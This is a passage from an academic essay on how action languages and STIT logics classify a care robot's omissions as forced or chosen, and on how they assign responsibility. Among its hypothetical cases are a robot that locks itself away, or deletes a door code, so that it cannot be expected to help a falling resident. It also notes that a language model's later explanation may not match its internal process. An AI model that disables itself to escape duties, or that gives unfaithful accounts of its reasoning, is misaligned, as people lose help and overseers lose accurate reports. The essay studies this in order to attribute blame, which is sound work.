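Here `M` is an arm. Any two tasks can go to different arms, so every pair is still possible. Doing all three would require at least two actions with the same arm, which the priorities exclude. Each arm can do one of the three tasks or nothing, which gives sixteen valid sets of actions. These sets produce only the same seven combinations of tasks as before, because the robot can do most combinations in more than one way.

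The test now gives a verdict on each arm separately. If the left arm holds Ann and the right arm is idle, steadying Ben with the left arm is a forced omission and steadying him with the right arm is a chosen one. To get a single verdict on Ben, the program needs rules about tasks:

```
done(X,T)        :- performs(use(M,X),T).
task_chosen(X,T) :- chosen(use(M,X),T), not done(X,T).
task_forced(X,T) :- forced(use(M,X),T), not done(X,T),
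                    not task_chosen(X,T).
```

When the robot does not steady Ben, the omission is chosen if at least one arm could have steadied him, and forced if an arm could reach him but neither was free. If the left arm holds Ann and the right arm presses the alarm, both ways of steadying Ben conflict with something the robot is doing, so the omission is forced.

The programmer had to order the tasks to write the priorities, and the order above puts Ann before Ben and both before the alarm. This ranking looks like a moral judgement in a layer that is supposed to contain only facts. Under the formal definition, the order of two actions makes no difference, because neither order allows both in the same set. The order does matter in the printed program, which drops Ben if a scenario assigns the left arm to both residents. The rule that discards such scenarios removes this effect, but declaring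 the two actions incompatible without ranking them would be cleaner.

Ranking can also rule out too much. Suppose five robots stand in a ring with one tool between each pair of neighbours, and each robot needs both of the tools beside it. Neighbours cannot work at the same time, but robots that are not neighbours can. Using priorities to keep neighbours from working together means ranking every neighbouring pair. With an odd number of robots, the priorities cannot alternate in direction all the way around the ring, so there must be three robots in a row, A, B and C, with A above B and B above C. Priorities in the 2022 language form a partial order, so A is also above C, and those two robots cannot work at once even though they share no tool. Marking neighbours as incompatible without ranking them would avoid this problem.

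Answer set programming can also count arms directly. The programmer states how many arms each action needs and excludes any step that uses more than two. An omission is forced if the omitted action needs more arms than the robot has free. This is probably the easiest method for a robot with identical arms, and it handles actions that need different numbers of arms. If the robot is steadying Ann with one arm, not steadying Ben is a chosen omission because that takes only the other arm, but not lifting him is a forced one because lifting takes both. Speaking to Ben needs no arms, so a lack of free arms can never force the robot to stay silent.

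### Concurrent actions in other languages

Researchers worked on concurrency in action languages long before anyone used it for machine ethics. Lin and Shoham (1992) distinguish a "global" action, which covers everything done in a step, from the primitive actions that make it up. They also mention earlier proposals that wrote *a* + *b* for doing *a* and *b* simultaneously. These languages were not designed to represent omissions, but the compatibility test works on any language that determines which sets of actions are possible.

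Baral and Gelfond's *Reasoning about Effects of Concurrent Actions* extends the simple action language $\mathcal{A}$ to allow simultaneous actions. In the extended language, $\mathcal{A}_C$, a set of actions can have effects that none of its members has alone. Bornscheuer and Thielscher's *Explicit and Implicit Indeterminism* (1997) illustrates this with an electric door. Running into the closed door hurts, pulling the door closes it, and activating the opener by itself only wakes a dog sleeping nearby. Activating the opener while running into the door opens it, and nobody gets hurt. The rule for this combination overrides the general rule that running into the door hurts, because it is more specific.

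In $\mathcal{A}_C$, any two of these three actions have a defined result when done together, but the result of all three is undefined because activating the opener while running into the door opens it and pulling closes it. Under Baral and Gelfond's approach, this is a sign that nobody can do all three at once. Pulling is therefore a forced omission for an agent that activates the opener and runs into the door.

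This is the pattern that priorities between pairs could not express for the care robot. $\mathcal{A}_C$ can express it because a pair of actions can have an effect of its own that conflicts with a third action. A programmer could rule out the robot doing all three tasks together without naming its arms, by stating that the combination makes some invented fluent both true and false. But that fluent would represent nothing in the room, and with ten tasks there would be 120 forbidden groups of three. One rule with variables could cover them all, but naming the arms explains why the groups are impossible.

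$\mathcal{A}_C$ has no automatic events, and Sarmiento and colleagues emphasize this difference from their own language. In $\mathcal{A}_C$, a programmer would have to represent Ben's fall as somebody's action or as an effect of one. Bourgne places the group's language between $\mathcal{A}_C$ and more expressive languages such as PDDL+, a planning language that also allows actions with a duration.

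Bornscheuer and Thielscher reject the view that actions with contradictory effects cannot happen together. They argue that this view treats "open" and "close" as names for results. If closing a door means leaving it closed, nobody can open and close it at once. But if "pull" and "push" name movements, two people can pull and push the same door at the same moment, and one of them will fail. Bornscheuer and Thielscher therefore let any actions happen together. When effects conflict, they treat the disputed fluent as uncertain and keep everything else. If someone activates the opener, runs into the door and pulls it at the same time, the door may end up open or closed, but the dog wakes up either way.

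They also point out that in $\mathcal{A}_C$, a conflict over a door in China would make it impossible to infer that switching off a light in Germany makes it go out. This is a good reason to handle conflicts locally when predicting what will happen. Local handling matters less for omissions, because the test starts from a step that really occurred, and any new conflict must involve the action the test adds.

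In Bornscheuer and Thielscher's language, every set of actions has at least one possible outcome, so the test would classify every omission as chosen. This is right in the sense that a robot with one hand on Ann and the other on the alarm could also have lunged at Ben. But it would have let go of Ann, and someone who asks whether the robot could have steadied Ben too wants to know whether it could have kept hold of both. In a language like this, the test must also require that the added action and the actions already performed all achieve their effects in every possible outcome. Pulling the door would then be a forced omission again, because adding it leaves the door's state uncertain.

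Programs in the robot language Golog contain sequences, loops and open choices between actions. In *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, Claßen and Delgrande add negated programs and joint execution to express duties that apply when someone has neglected another duty, such as the duty not to tell a neighbour that you are coming if you are not going to help. Negation and joint execution seem to be what a model of omissions needs.

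However, a trace in their logic assigns exactly one action to each point in time. Negating "help" means performing some action other than helping. Executing two programs jointly means finding one sequence of actions that satisfies both. For example, "open the door" together with "open the door and then leave" is the same as "open the door and then leave". An agent can never jointly execute two different single actions, because one point in time would have to contain both. It must also always perform some action, although a programmer could define one called "wait". Each action therefore excludes every other, and the test would label every omission as forced. This limitation doesn't matter for the logic's own purpose, which is to reason about duties over sequences of actions.

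Programmers also have to write negated programs carefully to exclude unavailable actions. Claßen and Delgrande can express a precondition as a check before the action, as in "check that the neighbour is within reach, then help". The negation of that whole program is satisfied whenever the check fails, even if the person is fifty miles away. To represent an omission, the programmer has to negate only the action, as in "check that the neighbour is within reach, then do something other than help".

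The following table applies the basic test to two omissions. In the first, the robot steadies Ann and leaves its other arm idle while Ben is within reach. In the second, it presses the bed's "up" button and does not press "down". It is sensible to call not steadying Ben chosen and not pressing "down" forced, if pressing "down" means lowering the bed.

| Language | Not steadying Ben | Not pressing "down" |
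|---|---|---|
| Sarmiento and colleagues | chosen | forced if the buttons have a priority, otherwise chosen |
| Baral and Gelfond | chosen | forced |
| Bornscheuer and Thielscher | chosen | chosen |
| Claßen and Delgrande | forced | forced |

### How the list of actions changes the answer

Naming the arms fixes one problem but creates another. Suppose that only the left arm can reach the alarm, while either arm can reach Ann. The robot steadies Ann with its left arm and leaves the right arm idle. It could not have added pressing the alarm to what it did, because its left arm was already holding Ann. The test therefore classifies the omission as forced, even though the robot could have held Ann with its right arm and pressed the alarm with its left. If the program's list contained only "steady Ann" and "press the alarm", the test would classify the same omission as chosen.

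The two lists give different answers because they describe what the robot did differently. One keeps the exact movements fixed, and the other keeps only the tasks. A program that names arms can still ask the broader question. Let $\text{tasks}(X)$ be the tasks that a set of actions $X$ accomplishes. An omitted task $k$ is then chosen if

$$\exists X:\quad \text{fits}(S_t, X) \;\text{ and }\; \text{tasks}(P_t) \cup \{k\} \subseteq \text{tasks}(X)$$

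In words, there must be some way for the robot to do everything it accomplished and the missing task as well. This seems closer to what people want to know when they ask whether the robot had to leave the alarm alone. It also prevents an omission from counting as forced just because the robot worked inefficiently. If the robot uses both arms to steady Ann when one would do, its failure to steady Ben is forced under the original test but chosen under the broader one. If Ann is heavy and needs both arms, the programmer has to specify this, for example by making "steady Ann with both arms" a separate task.

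A list can also contain entries that are not really actions. Suppose the programmer adds "keep the right arm still" and makes it incompatible with every other use of that arm. A robot that steadies Ann and leaves its right arm idle now counts as performing two actions, and it can no longer add steadying Ben. Its chosen omission now counts as forced only because the list treats idleness as an action. Similarly, if a general "do nothing" option excludes every other action, all of an idle agent's omissions count as forced when they should count as chosen.

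The programmer cannot delete every entry for keeping still, because keeping still sometimes achieves something. A robot that holds a shelf in place changes no fluents, but it prevents the shelf from falling. In the 2022 language, holding the shelf therefore has priority over the automatic event of its falling. Keeping an empty arm still has no effects and has priority only over other uses of the arm, so the test can safely ignore performed actions of this kind.

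Duplicate entries can cause a similar error. If the robot calls the nurse by pressing the alarm, but the list contains "press the alarm" and "call the nurse" as separate tasks for an arm, a robot that presses the alarm and steadies Ann is counted as forced to omit calling the nurse, even though it has called the nurse. By Bornscheuer and Thielscher's distinction, one entry names a movement and the other names its result, so the programmer should describe calling the nurse as an effect of pressing the alarm.

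The length of a time step matters too. Pressing the alarm might take one second. If a step lasts ten seconds, the robot could hold Ann with one arm, press the alarm with the other and then use that arm to steady Ben, all in the same step. If a step lasts one second, the robot has to leave one of the three tasks for later. The 2022 language has discrete time steps but no durations, so it doesn't determine how long a step should be. The programmer should probably make steps short enough that an arm cannot finish one task and start another in the same step. But many tasks will then last several steps, so an action the robot began earlier may keep an arm busy and limit what else the robot can do.

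## Ability, knowledge and earlier decisions

The compatibility test can label an omission as chosen even if the agent never considered the action. Someone who asks whether the care robot chose to let Ben fall probably also wants to know whether it noticed that it could steady him and, if so, how it handled that option.

### Forbearing

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave an early definition of forbearance in *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963). An agent forbears to do something if the agent can do it but does not. A person therefore does not forbear to close a window that is already closed, or to change the weather, because they can do neither.

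This is close to what the logic programs call an omission. Von Wright considered it the weakest of several meanings of forbearing. In a stronger sense, agents forbear only what they know they can do on that occasion. In a sense stronger than that, they also decide not to do it, and in the strongest they feel tempted to do it, as when someone abstains from drinking. A program that derives an omission from the facts that an action was available and was not performed represents only the weakest sense.

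"Can" is ambiguous too. A person who opens a complicated lock by fumbling with it could open it on that occasion, but does not have the ability to open such locks. According to von Wright, a person has that ability only if they normally succeed when they try. Someone with the ability may still fail on a particular day because of an unforeseen obstacle. In an action language, the list of actions roughly represents the agent's abilities, and the preconditions represent its opportunities. Failed attempts are harder to represent, because when an action occurs, it normally has all its effects.

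Von Wright counts a failed attempt as forbearing, so an agent with the ability and opportunity to do something always either does it or forbears. He admits that this is a choice of terminology and that failed attempts could have their own category. A separate category seems better for a robot, because one that lunges for Ben and misses should not have the same record as one that stood still. A programmer can distinguish the two cases by listing "reach for Ben" as the action and making Ben's steadiness depend on whether the robot gets hold of him.

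### Seeing to it that

Logicians can express "can but does not" more exactly in STIT (short for "sees to it that"), a family of logics about agents and the outcomes they guarantee. Its models are trees, in which a moment is a point where the future can branch and a history is one complete path. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories into groups. The agent's choice determines which group the actual history belongs to, but not which history within the group it is.

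Suppose Ben stumbles, and the robot can steady him or leave him. If it leaves him, he may or may not catch a handrail. The robot cannot influence the weather.

| History | The robot's choice | Ben | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | steady Ben | stays up | dry |
| $h_2$ | steady Ben | stays up | rain |
| $h_3$ | leave Ben | catches the rail and stays up | dry |
| $h_4$ | leave Ben | falls | rain |

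Let $[r]A$ mean that $A$ is true on every history in the group the robot has chosen, and let $\Diamond A$ mean that $A$ is true on at least one history through that moment. The deliberative operator, which Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, used to study action, omission and ability, combines the two:

$$[r]_d A \;=\; [r]A \wedge \Diamond \neg A$$

In words, the robot's choice guarantees $A$, and $A$ could have been false. Without the second condition, an agent would count as seeing to it that $A$ even when $A$ was inevitable, as when $A$ is "two and two make four".

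Let $b$ mean that Ben stays up. On $h_1$ the robot sees to $b$, because Ben stays up on both histories in the group and could have fallen, as he does on $h_4$. Ben also stays up on $h_3$, but the robot does not see to it, because its choice left open whether he would fall.

To refrain from seeing to $A$ is to see to it that one does not see to $A$. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) quotes a description of this as "an embedding of a non-acting within an acting". The definition sounds more active than von Wright's, but *Seeing to it that*, a set of lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum, shows that the two are equivalent in this logic:

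$$[r]_d \neg [r]_d A \;\leftrightarrow\; \neg [r]_d A \wedge \Diamond [r]_d A$$

To prove the equivalence, first suppose the robot does not see to $A$ but could have. Whether it sees to $A$ depends only on which group of histories it chose, so its choice guarantees that it does not see to $A$. Another choice would have made it see to $A$, so this was not inevitable, and both conditions of the deliberative operator hold. Conversely, suppose the robot deliberatively sees to it that it does not see to $A$. Then it does not see to $A$, and by the operator's second condition, it could have.

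On $h_3$ and $h_4$, then, the robot refrains from seeing to it that Ben stays up. The robot never refrains from seeing to it that it rains, because no choice would guarantee rain. The logic programs treat unavailable actions the same way. Paul McNamara notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* that the two definitions are provably equivalent only in some logics of agency.

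The equivalence also means that the definition, although it sounds active, adds no condition on the agent's mental state. A robot that never noticed Ben still sees to it that it does not see to his staying up.

### Choices without parts

In a standard STIT model, the agent makes one choice at each moment. When the care robot has two arms and three tasks within reach, its seven scenarios become seven possible choices. One of these is "steady Ann and press the alarm", which the logic does not divide into two actions. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) explains that formulas in basic STIT mention agents and outcomes but contain no terms for actions, which is why logicians have called it a "logic of actions without actions".

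Suppose Ben will certainly fall unless the robot steadies him. The robot could steady Ann with one arm and press the alarm with the other, or steady Ann and leave the other arm idle. The formula for refraining from keeping Ben up is true in both cases, because another choice would have kept him on his feet. It shows that the fall was avoidable, but not whether the omission was forced or chosen.

A longer formula partly solves the problem. Let $a$ mean that Ann stays up and $l$ that the alarm rings. If the robot has two arms, $\Diamond[r](a \wedge b)$ is true and $\Diamond[r](a \wedge b \wedge l)$ is false. The robot that steadied only Ann could have kept both Ann and Ben up, but the robot that also pressed the alarm could not have kept Ben up as well as achieving its two results. This resembles the broader version of the compatibility test, which holds the robot's tasks fixed and lets its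 movements vary.

But the formula compares only results. Suppose Ann was never going to fall, and the robot holds her anyway while pressing the alarm. Ann stays up whatever the robot does, so the robot does not see to her staying up. The only result it sees to is the alarm, which it could have pressed while keeping Ben up. The formula correctly implies that the robot could have saved Ben without making anyone worse off. It cannot express that holding Ann kept the robot from saving Ben, because nothing in the language stands for holding Ann.

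STIT also requires that every combination of different agents' choices at a moment be possible. The Bochum lecture notes give the example of Tim and Tom. A model cannot give Tim the choice of seeing to it that they dance together and Tom the choice of seeing to it that they do not, because they could not both make those choices at the same moment. Likewise, if there is room for only one helper beside Ben, "steady Ben" cannot be a choice for both the robot and the nurse, but "reach for Ben" can, with the outcome depending on who gets there first.

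### Active and passive responsibility

In 2014, Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin and Eunate Mayor used STIT to separate two kinds of responsibility for an outcome. An agent is actively responsible if its choice guarantees the outcome regardless of what others do and the outcome was not inevitable, the same conditions as for the deliberative operator. An agent is passively responsible if the outcome occurs and the agent could have prevented it by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same.

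*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to strategies, which are complete plans for responding to whatever happens. (LTLf is a logic of finite sequences of events.) In the paper's example, a robot looks after a plant and can water it in the morning, the evening, both or neither. Rain also waters the plant. If the robot never waters it and it never rains, the robot is passively responsible for the plant going without water.

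De Giacomo and colleagues add a stricter notion for agents that cannot know what the weather will do. Passive responsibility is "inexcusable" if some other strategy would have prevented the outcome and would also have done at least as well in every other kind of weather. Suppose the aim is for the plant to get water exactly once:

| The robot's strategy | No rain | Rain in the evening only |
|---|---|---|
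| Water in the morning only | once | twice |
| Never water | never | once |

If the robot waters the plant in the morning and it rains in the evening, the plant gets too much water. The robot is passively responsible, because leaving the plant alone would have been right in that weather. But it has an excuse, because leaving the plant alone would have failed on a dry day. There is always a strategy with no inexcusable failures, so a robot can in principle always avoid being responsible without an excuse.

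The excuse covers uncertainty but not a conflict of duties. When the care robot steadies Ann and presses the alarm, it is inexcusably responsible for Ben's fall, even though both its arms were full, because steadying Ben would have been the better strategy for preventing his fall whatever else happened. The result changes if the outcome being assessed is "at least one of the three tasks remains undone". No strategy could have prevented that, so the robot is not responsible for it at all. Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes to combine before the analysis can reflect the robot's limits.

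The words "active" and "passive" are also misleading. De Giacomo and colleagues describe passive responsibility as merely letting something happen, but by their definitions an agent can be actively responsible for an outcome by standing still. If Jones watches his cousin drown and nobody else can reach the boy, his choice to stand there guarantees the death, so he is as actively responsible as Smith, who holds his cousin under the water. If a neighbour could have rescued the boy but did not, Jones's choice does not guarantee the death, and he is only passively responsible. The distinction therefore depends partly on who else was around, which most defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing would consider irrelevant to whether Jones killed the boy.

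Two versions of the definition of passive responsibility can give different answers when agents have to act together. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, holds an agent passively responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the outcome would not happen. Suppose Ben is so heavy that it takes both the nurse and the robot to hold him. The nurse reaches out, the robot does not, and Ben falls. The robot is passively responsible by Lorini, Longin and Mayor's test, which keeps the nurse's choice fixed, but not by Ramírez Abarca's, because it could not have guaranteed that the nurse would help. Lorini, Longin and Mayor's answer seems right after the fact, since the nurse did help.

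### Deciding against the impossible

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a man on a beach who sees a child drowning. He believes he could easily swim out and save the child, but decides not to bother. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. Fischer and Ravizza call this case "Sharks". They think the man is not responsible for failing to save the child, although he may well be responsible for not trying.

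Zimmerman (1981), in *Taking Some of the Mystery out of Omissions*, gives a case with the same structure. Smith is sitting in a chair when he sees a car crash in the street. He decides not to help, but someone has tied him to the chair without his noticing, so he could not have got up. Zimmerman concludes that Smith omitted to try to help, but did not omit to help. Von Wright had made the same distinction about a man beside a river that is too wide for him to swim. The man cannot forbear to cross it, but if he is unsure whether he could make it, he can forbear to try.

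By contrast, Elazar Weinryb's account of refraining, which Zimmerman discusses, requires only that agents believe they can act. On that view, Smith refrained from helping although he was tied down. The disagreement matters less once it is clear whether a verdict is about Smith's decision or its effect. His decision is evidence of how he will treat the next accident, whether or not he could have moved, but it made no difference to the people in the car.

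In *Omissions and Other Acts* (1985), Alison McIntyre argues that people can be responsible for an action even if they were unable to refrain from it, but can be responsible for an omission only if they were able to act. Zimmerman agrees that an omission requires the ability to act, but suspects that people may sometimes be responsible for not doing something they could not have done.

A logic-based program can handle "Sharks" if it divides actions finely enough. Suppose it lists only "rescue the child", with the precondition that the way is clear. The sharks make this precondition false, so the action is unavailable. The program then derives no omission and doesn't record the man's decision. If the programmer lists "swim towards the child" separately, that action is available and the man omits it. The rescue becomes an outcome that depends on both the swimming and the sharks.

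The same separation would help with machines. Suppose the care robot evaluates Ben's situation and decides to leave its right arm idle, without having detected that the arm's motor is dead. A program that has the motor fault in its input will not classify the robot's failure to steady Ben as an omission. But the engineers who repair the motor should want to know about the decision, because the arm will work next time.

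### Forgetting

An agent that forgets is in the opposite position, able to act but without having decided not to. Suppose the nurse asks the care robot at two o'clock to look in on Ben at three. The robot's list of pending tasks overflows and the request is lost, so at three o'clock the robot is standing in the corridor with both arms free. Its omission counts as chosen, although it never decided against going.

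Berreby and colleagues call every omission a volition, but they do not apply this consistently. Their 2018 program builds alternative scenarios for its counterfactual tests, and if a new action becomes possible in one of them, the program leaves it unperformed. They explain that performing the action would add a volition from outside, and that omissions are the default. But if every omission is a volition, leaving the action unperformed also adds one. The program seems to treat omissions as volitions when it assigns responsibility but not when it constructs alternatives.

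Zimmerman separates the two by defining omission broadly and adding conditions for intentional omission. An agent intentionally omits an action if all of the following hold:

- The agent could have performed the action or some alternative, but not both.
- The agent believes this.
- The agent intends not to perform the action.
- The agent intentionally does the alternative.

In the version where nobody has tied him down, Smith meets these conditions when he stays in his rocking chair. He also omits to fetch a glass of water, but not intentionally, because he has no intention to go without one. If he had been too nervous to decide whether to help, his omission to help would not have been intentional either. He might have known that he could help and that he was not helping, but he would not have settled on anything. Zimmerman uses this kind of indecision to argue against accounts of intentional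 omission that require only awareness.

The belief in question must be "occurrent", meaning that it is in the agent's mind at the time. Forgetting fails this condition. A nurse who forgets Ben's medicine still knows, in the ordinary sense, that he needs it and would say so if asked, but the knowledge is not active when the medicine is due. Kärki (2019), in *Investigating the Other Side of Agency*, similarly holds that an omission is intentional only if the agent has some awareness and control of its own mental processes about the action not done. Kärki adds that outside observers easily mistake intentional omissions for passivity, so researchers should ask the agents themselves.

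For a robot, the nearest equivalent to asking is reading its planning log, if the planner records each action it evaluated and the result. A robot without such a log cannot supply this information afterwards. If the robot contains a language model, its later explanation may not match what happened inside it.

Someone who forgets to act has not decided against acting, but may still be to blame. Zimmerman notes that standard cases of negligence are unintentional omissions. If a program excused every omission a robot had not considered, robots could avoid blame by considering as little as possible.

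### The robot in the storeroom

An agent can also deprive itself of an opportunity before it arises. Suppose the care robot can steady Ben only when he is off balance and within reach. At step 1, while Ben is standing safely, the robot goes into a storeroom and locks the door. At step 2 Ben stumbles, and at step 3 he falls.

| Step | What happens | Why steadying Ben is unavailable | Omission to steady Ben |
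|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the robot locks itself in the storeroom | he is not off balance | none |
| 2 | Ben stumbles | he is out of reach and not yet off balance | none |
| 3 | Ben falls | he is out of reach | none |

At no step does the robot omit to steady Ben. The 2018 model does contain a relation for what it did instead. An event excludes an action if it removes one of the action's preconditions, the other preconditions are in place, and the action never becomes available. (The event can also do this indirectly, through a chain of automatic events.) Locking the door removed the precondition that Ben was within reach, so it excluded steadying him. A further rule, slightly simplified here, extends this to the omission:

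```
excludes(E,T,omit(D,X)) :- excludes(E,T,act(D,X)).
```

Under this rule, any event that excludes an action also excludes its omission, no matter who performed the event. The robot therefore does not count as omitting to help if it locks its own door. That result would be right if the nurse had locked the robot in, because the robot would have had no chance to help and should not be blamed.

Von Wright would describe the robot locked in by the nurse differently. He writes that hindering people from doing something means forcing them to forbear it. They keep their general ability and lose only the chance to succeed on that occasion, whereas an injury may remove the ability itself. The 2018 rule treats a locked door and a broken arm the same way, since each makes a precondition false.

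The printed rules can also fail to record the exclusion. They require that the excluded action "cannot arise" anywhere in the scenario, and an action counts as able to arise if the agent performed or omitted it at any time. If Ben had also stumbled at breakfast and the robot had steadied him, the program would no longer derive that locking the door in the afternoon excluded steadying him. A robot that had helped once could therefore disable itself later without the program recording even the exclusion. Limiting the condition to the period after the excluding event would solve this case.

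### Tracing blame to an earlier act

The usual reply to cases of self-disabling is that the blame traces back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver who can no longer brake in time is to blame because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, the robot is to blame for locking the door, and its inability at step 3 is no excuse.

Zimmerman's definition of omission allows for this by assigning two times to each omission. Agents omit at time $t$ to do something at a later time $t'$ if they are able at $t$ to do it at $t'$ but do not do it at $t'$. At step 1, the robot could still have stayed in the room and steadied Ben at step 3. It therefore omits at step 1 to steady him at step 3, although it omits nothing at step 3.

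The drawback of this definition is the large number of omissions it allows. Zimmerman accepts that a person who could go to the Bahamas is now omitting to sunbathe there thirty years from now. For a robot with three tasks and ten time steps, the ordinary definition allows at most 30 omissions, while this one allows up to 165. Most of them would interest no one, so a program would need a way to select those that matter.

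The "excludes" relation suggests a narrower approach, which looks only for opportunities that the agent itself removed:

```
self_disabled(D,X,Y,T) :- excludes(act(D,Y),T,act(D,X)).
```

Here the agent `D` made `X` impossible by doing `Y` at time `T`. An agent can also disable itself by an omission, such as not charging its battery, and this would need a similar rule. To apply either rule, the program must record the whole scenario, because the state at step 3 doesn't show who locked the door.

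A rule based on memory alone would flag far too much. A robot that goes to recharge can no longer steady Ben, and neither can a robot that goes to fetch a wheelchair from a storeroom whose door locks behind it. A third robot enters the storeroom to be out of the way when Ben stumbles. The rule gives the same result for all three. To distinguish them, a program must represent whether the robot believed that Ben was likely to stumble and that the door would lock, and what it intended by going in.

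Beliefs about other agents matter too. Berreby and colleagues compare a cook who lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can turn it off, with one who expects the next baker to turn it off. If the baker does not turn up and a fire starts, the second cook seems much less blameworthy. One of the causal tests in their program checks whether an event left later agents any chance to avoid its outcome, but it applies only once the program has causally linked the event to the outcome. The program links the locked door to the lost chance of steadying Ben but to nothing further, because it does not connect ruling out an action with what that action would have prevented.

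De Giacomo and colleagues avoid this gap by comparing the robot's whole strategy with its alternatives. Staying in the room would have allowed the robot to catch Ben, so it is passively responsible for his fall. But the robot that went to recharge is responsible too. Staying beside Ben is always at least as good for preventing his fall, so no reason for leaving excuses the robot if he then stumbles. Because the definition covers earlier choices but includes no information about beliefs or competing aims, the robot is responsible for almost everything that goes wrong.

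People can also deserve credit for earlier acts. Zimmerman discusses a man who gives his wife the keys to the liquor cabinet and two weeks later tries to break the cabinet open but fails. It would be odd to say that he refrained from drinking that evening, but he may deserve some praise for handing over the keys. An AI system that gives up its access to a dangerous tool is in a similar position if it later tries to use the tool and fails.

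Tracing works less well for forgetting. The nurse who forgot the medicine may have taken every reasonable precaution, in which case there is no earlier decision to blame. The care robot's lost task does trace back to a decision, but it may be an engineer's decision about how many pending tasks the robot could store.

### Adding knowledge and intentions

Some versions of STIT supply part of what is missing. Epistemic STIT adds an operator $K$ for what the agent knows. The agent knows something if it is true in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one.

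This gives a formal counterpart to von Wright's example of the lock. Suppose Ben is behind a door with a four-digit keypad, and the robot does not know the code. One of the 10,000 codes will open the door, so there is a choice that guarantees it:

$$\Diamond [r]\,\text{open}$$

But the robot cannot tell which of the 10,000 situations it is in, and any code it might enter would fail in all but one of them. There is therefore no choice that it knows will open the door, and the following formula is false:

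$$\Diamond K [r]\,\text{open}$$

According to *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022), logicians still disagree about how to express this second kind of ability in logic. Jan Broersen uses the formula above. John Horty and Eric Pacuit instead introduce types of action and a new operator meaning that the agent performs a type of action it knows will guarantee the result.

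It also matters when the agent knows something. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) distinguishes knowledge before a choice, during it and after its results are revealed, as well as knowing how to bring something about. If the robot found the right code on a nurse's clipboard ten minutes after Ben's fall, a report that recorded only that the robot knew the code would be accurate but very unfair.

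Ramírez Abarca combines knowledge with an operator $I$ for intention and uses them to define three levels of passive responsibility. Let $f$ mean that Ben falls:

| Level | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $f \wedge \Diamond[r]\neg f$ | Ben fell, and the robot could have prevented it |
| Informational | $f \wedge K\neg[r]\neg f \wedge \Diamond K[r]\neg f$ | the robot also knew that it was not preventing the fall, and could have knowingly prevented it |
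| Motivational | $f \wedge K\neg[r]\neg f \wedge I\neg[r]\neg f \wedge \Diamond K[r]\neg f$ | the robot also intended not to prevent it |

Each level includes the one above it. A robot that knows Ben is falling but cannot settle on a plan reaches the informational level, and one that has decided to let him fall reaches the motivational level. This captures most of Zimmerman's distinction between vacillating and intentionally omitting.

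The logic can represent forgetting only as ignorance. If the robot has lost the information that Ben might fall, it does not know that it is failing to prevent anything, so it is only causally responsible. The logic cannot represent a robot that has the information stored but does not consult it, because agents in this logic, as in most logics of knowledge, know every logical consequence of what they know and are aware of all their knowledge. The logic therefore has no counterpart to the requirement that a belief be in the agent's mind at the time.

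In "Sharks", the man could not have prevented the child's death, so all three formulas are false of him. Describing his decision requires replacing the child's death with an outcome he could have prevented, such as his staying on the beach. The operator $K$ cannot express his false belief about the rescue, because nobody can know something false. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add beliefs to a STIT logic of obligation in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021). They also hold that agents who do not know how to fulfil an obligation should in principle have an excuse for not fulfilling it.

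That principle is reasonable for a robot that never had the code to Ben's door, but less reasonable for one that deleted the code that morning so that nobody could expect it to go in. At the moment of the fall, neither robot could have knowingly opened the door, so neither is informationally responsible for leaving it closed. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that requiring this kind of ability leads to a policy of "leniency on blameworthy agents".

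To treat the two robots differently, the logic would have to represent what happened that morning. Ramírez Abarca's logic of responsibility has no operators for past or future and covers only intentions about the present, with long-term strategies left for future work. The framework of De Giacomo and colleagues includes strategies and algorithms for checking responsibility, but not beliefs or intentions. Reasoning in a combination of the two would probably be difficult to automate. The strategy checks can already take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the environment's description, and Ramírez Abarca leaves open whether any algorithm can decide which formulas of the logic with intentions are satisfiable.

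## How an omission can count as a cause

A lifeguard stays in her chair while a swimmer drowns. Most people would say he died partly because she did not go in, even though he was in the same trouble just before her omission and just after it. A rule against causing death can apply to her only if an omission can be a cause.

Bernstein, in *Omissions as Possibilities*, raises the same puzzle about a houseplant. Watering it one week keeps it green, and failing to water it the next week leaves it brown and wilted. The watering was an event, but it is much less clear what the failure was, whether it can cause anything, and which of the many things nobody did is to blame for the wilting. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, presents a dilemma in which theories that count absences as causes seem too permissive and theories that exclude them seem too restrictive.

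### Everyone who failed to water the plant

Suppose a homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if the neighbour had watered them, but they would also have lived if the postman or anyone else had. If not watering them is a cause of their death whenever watering them would have saved them, then everyone's omission is a cause, not just the neighbour's.

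In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a more careful condition, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) summarises. A cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Hot weather and a lack of water are together sufficient to kill the flowers, but not necessary, since a dog could have dug them up. The neighbour's omission is not sufficient, because it would have done no harm in a wet week, but hot weather alone would not have been sufficient either. Mackie's account therefore explains how an omission can be a cause even though it changes nothing. It does not obviously shorten the list of causes, because "nobody watered the flowers" includes an omission by every person in the world.

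Requiring that the agent could have acted rules out some omissions as causes. If the king was in Oslo that afternoon, his location alone guarantees that he did not water the flowers. Once the sufficient condition includes his location, his not watering them adds nothing, so it is no longer a necessary part of that condition. No such fact makes the failure of a neighbour who had a garden hose redundant.

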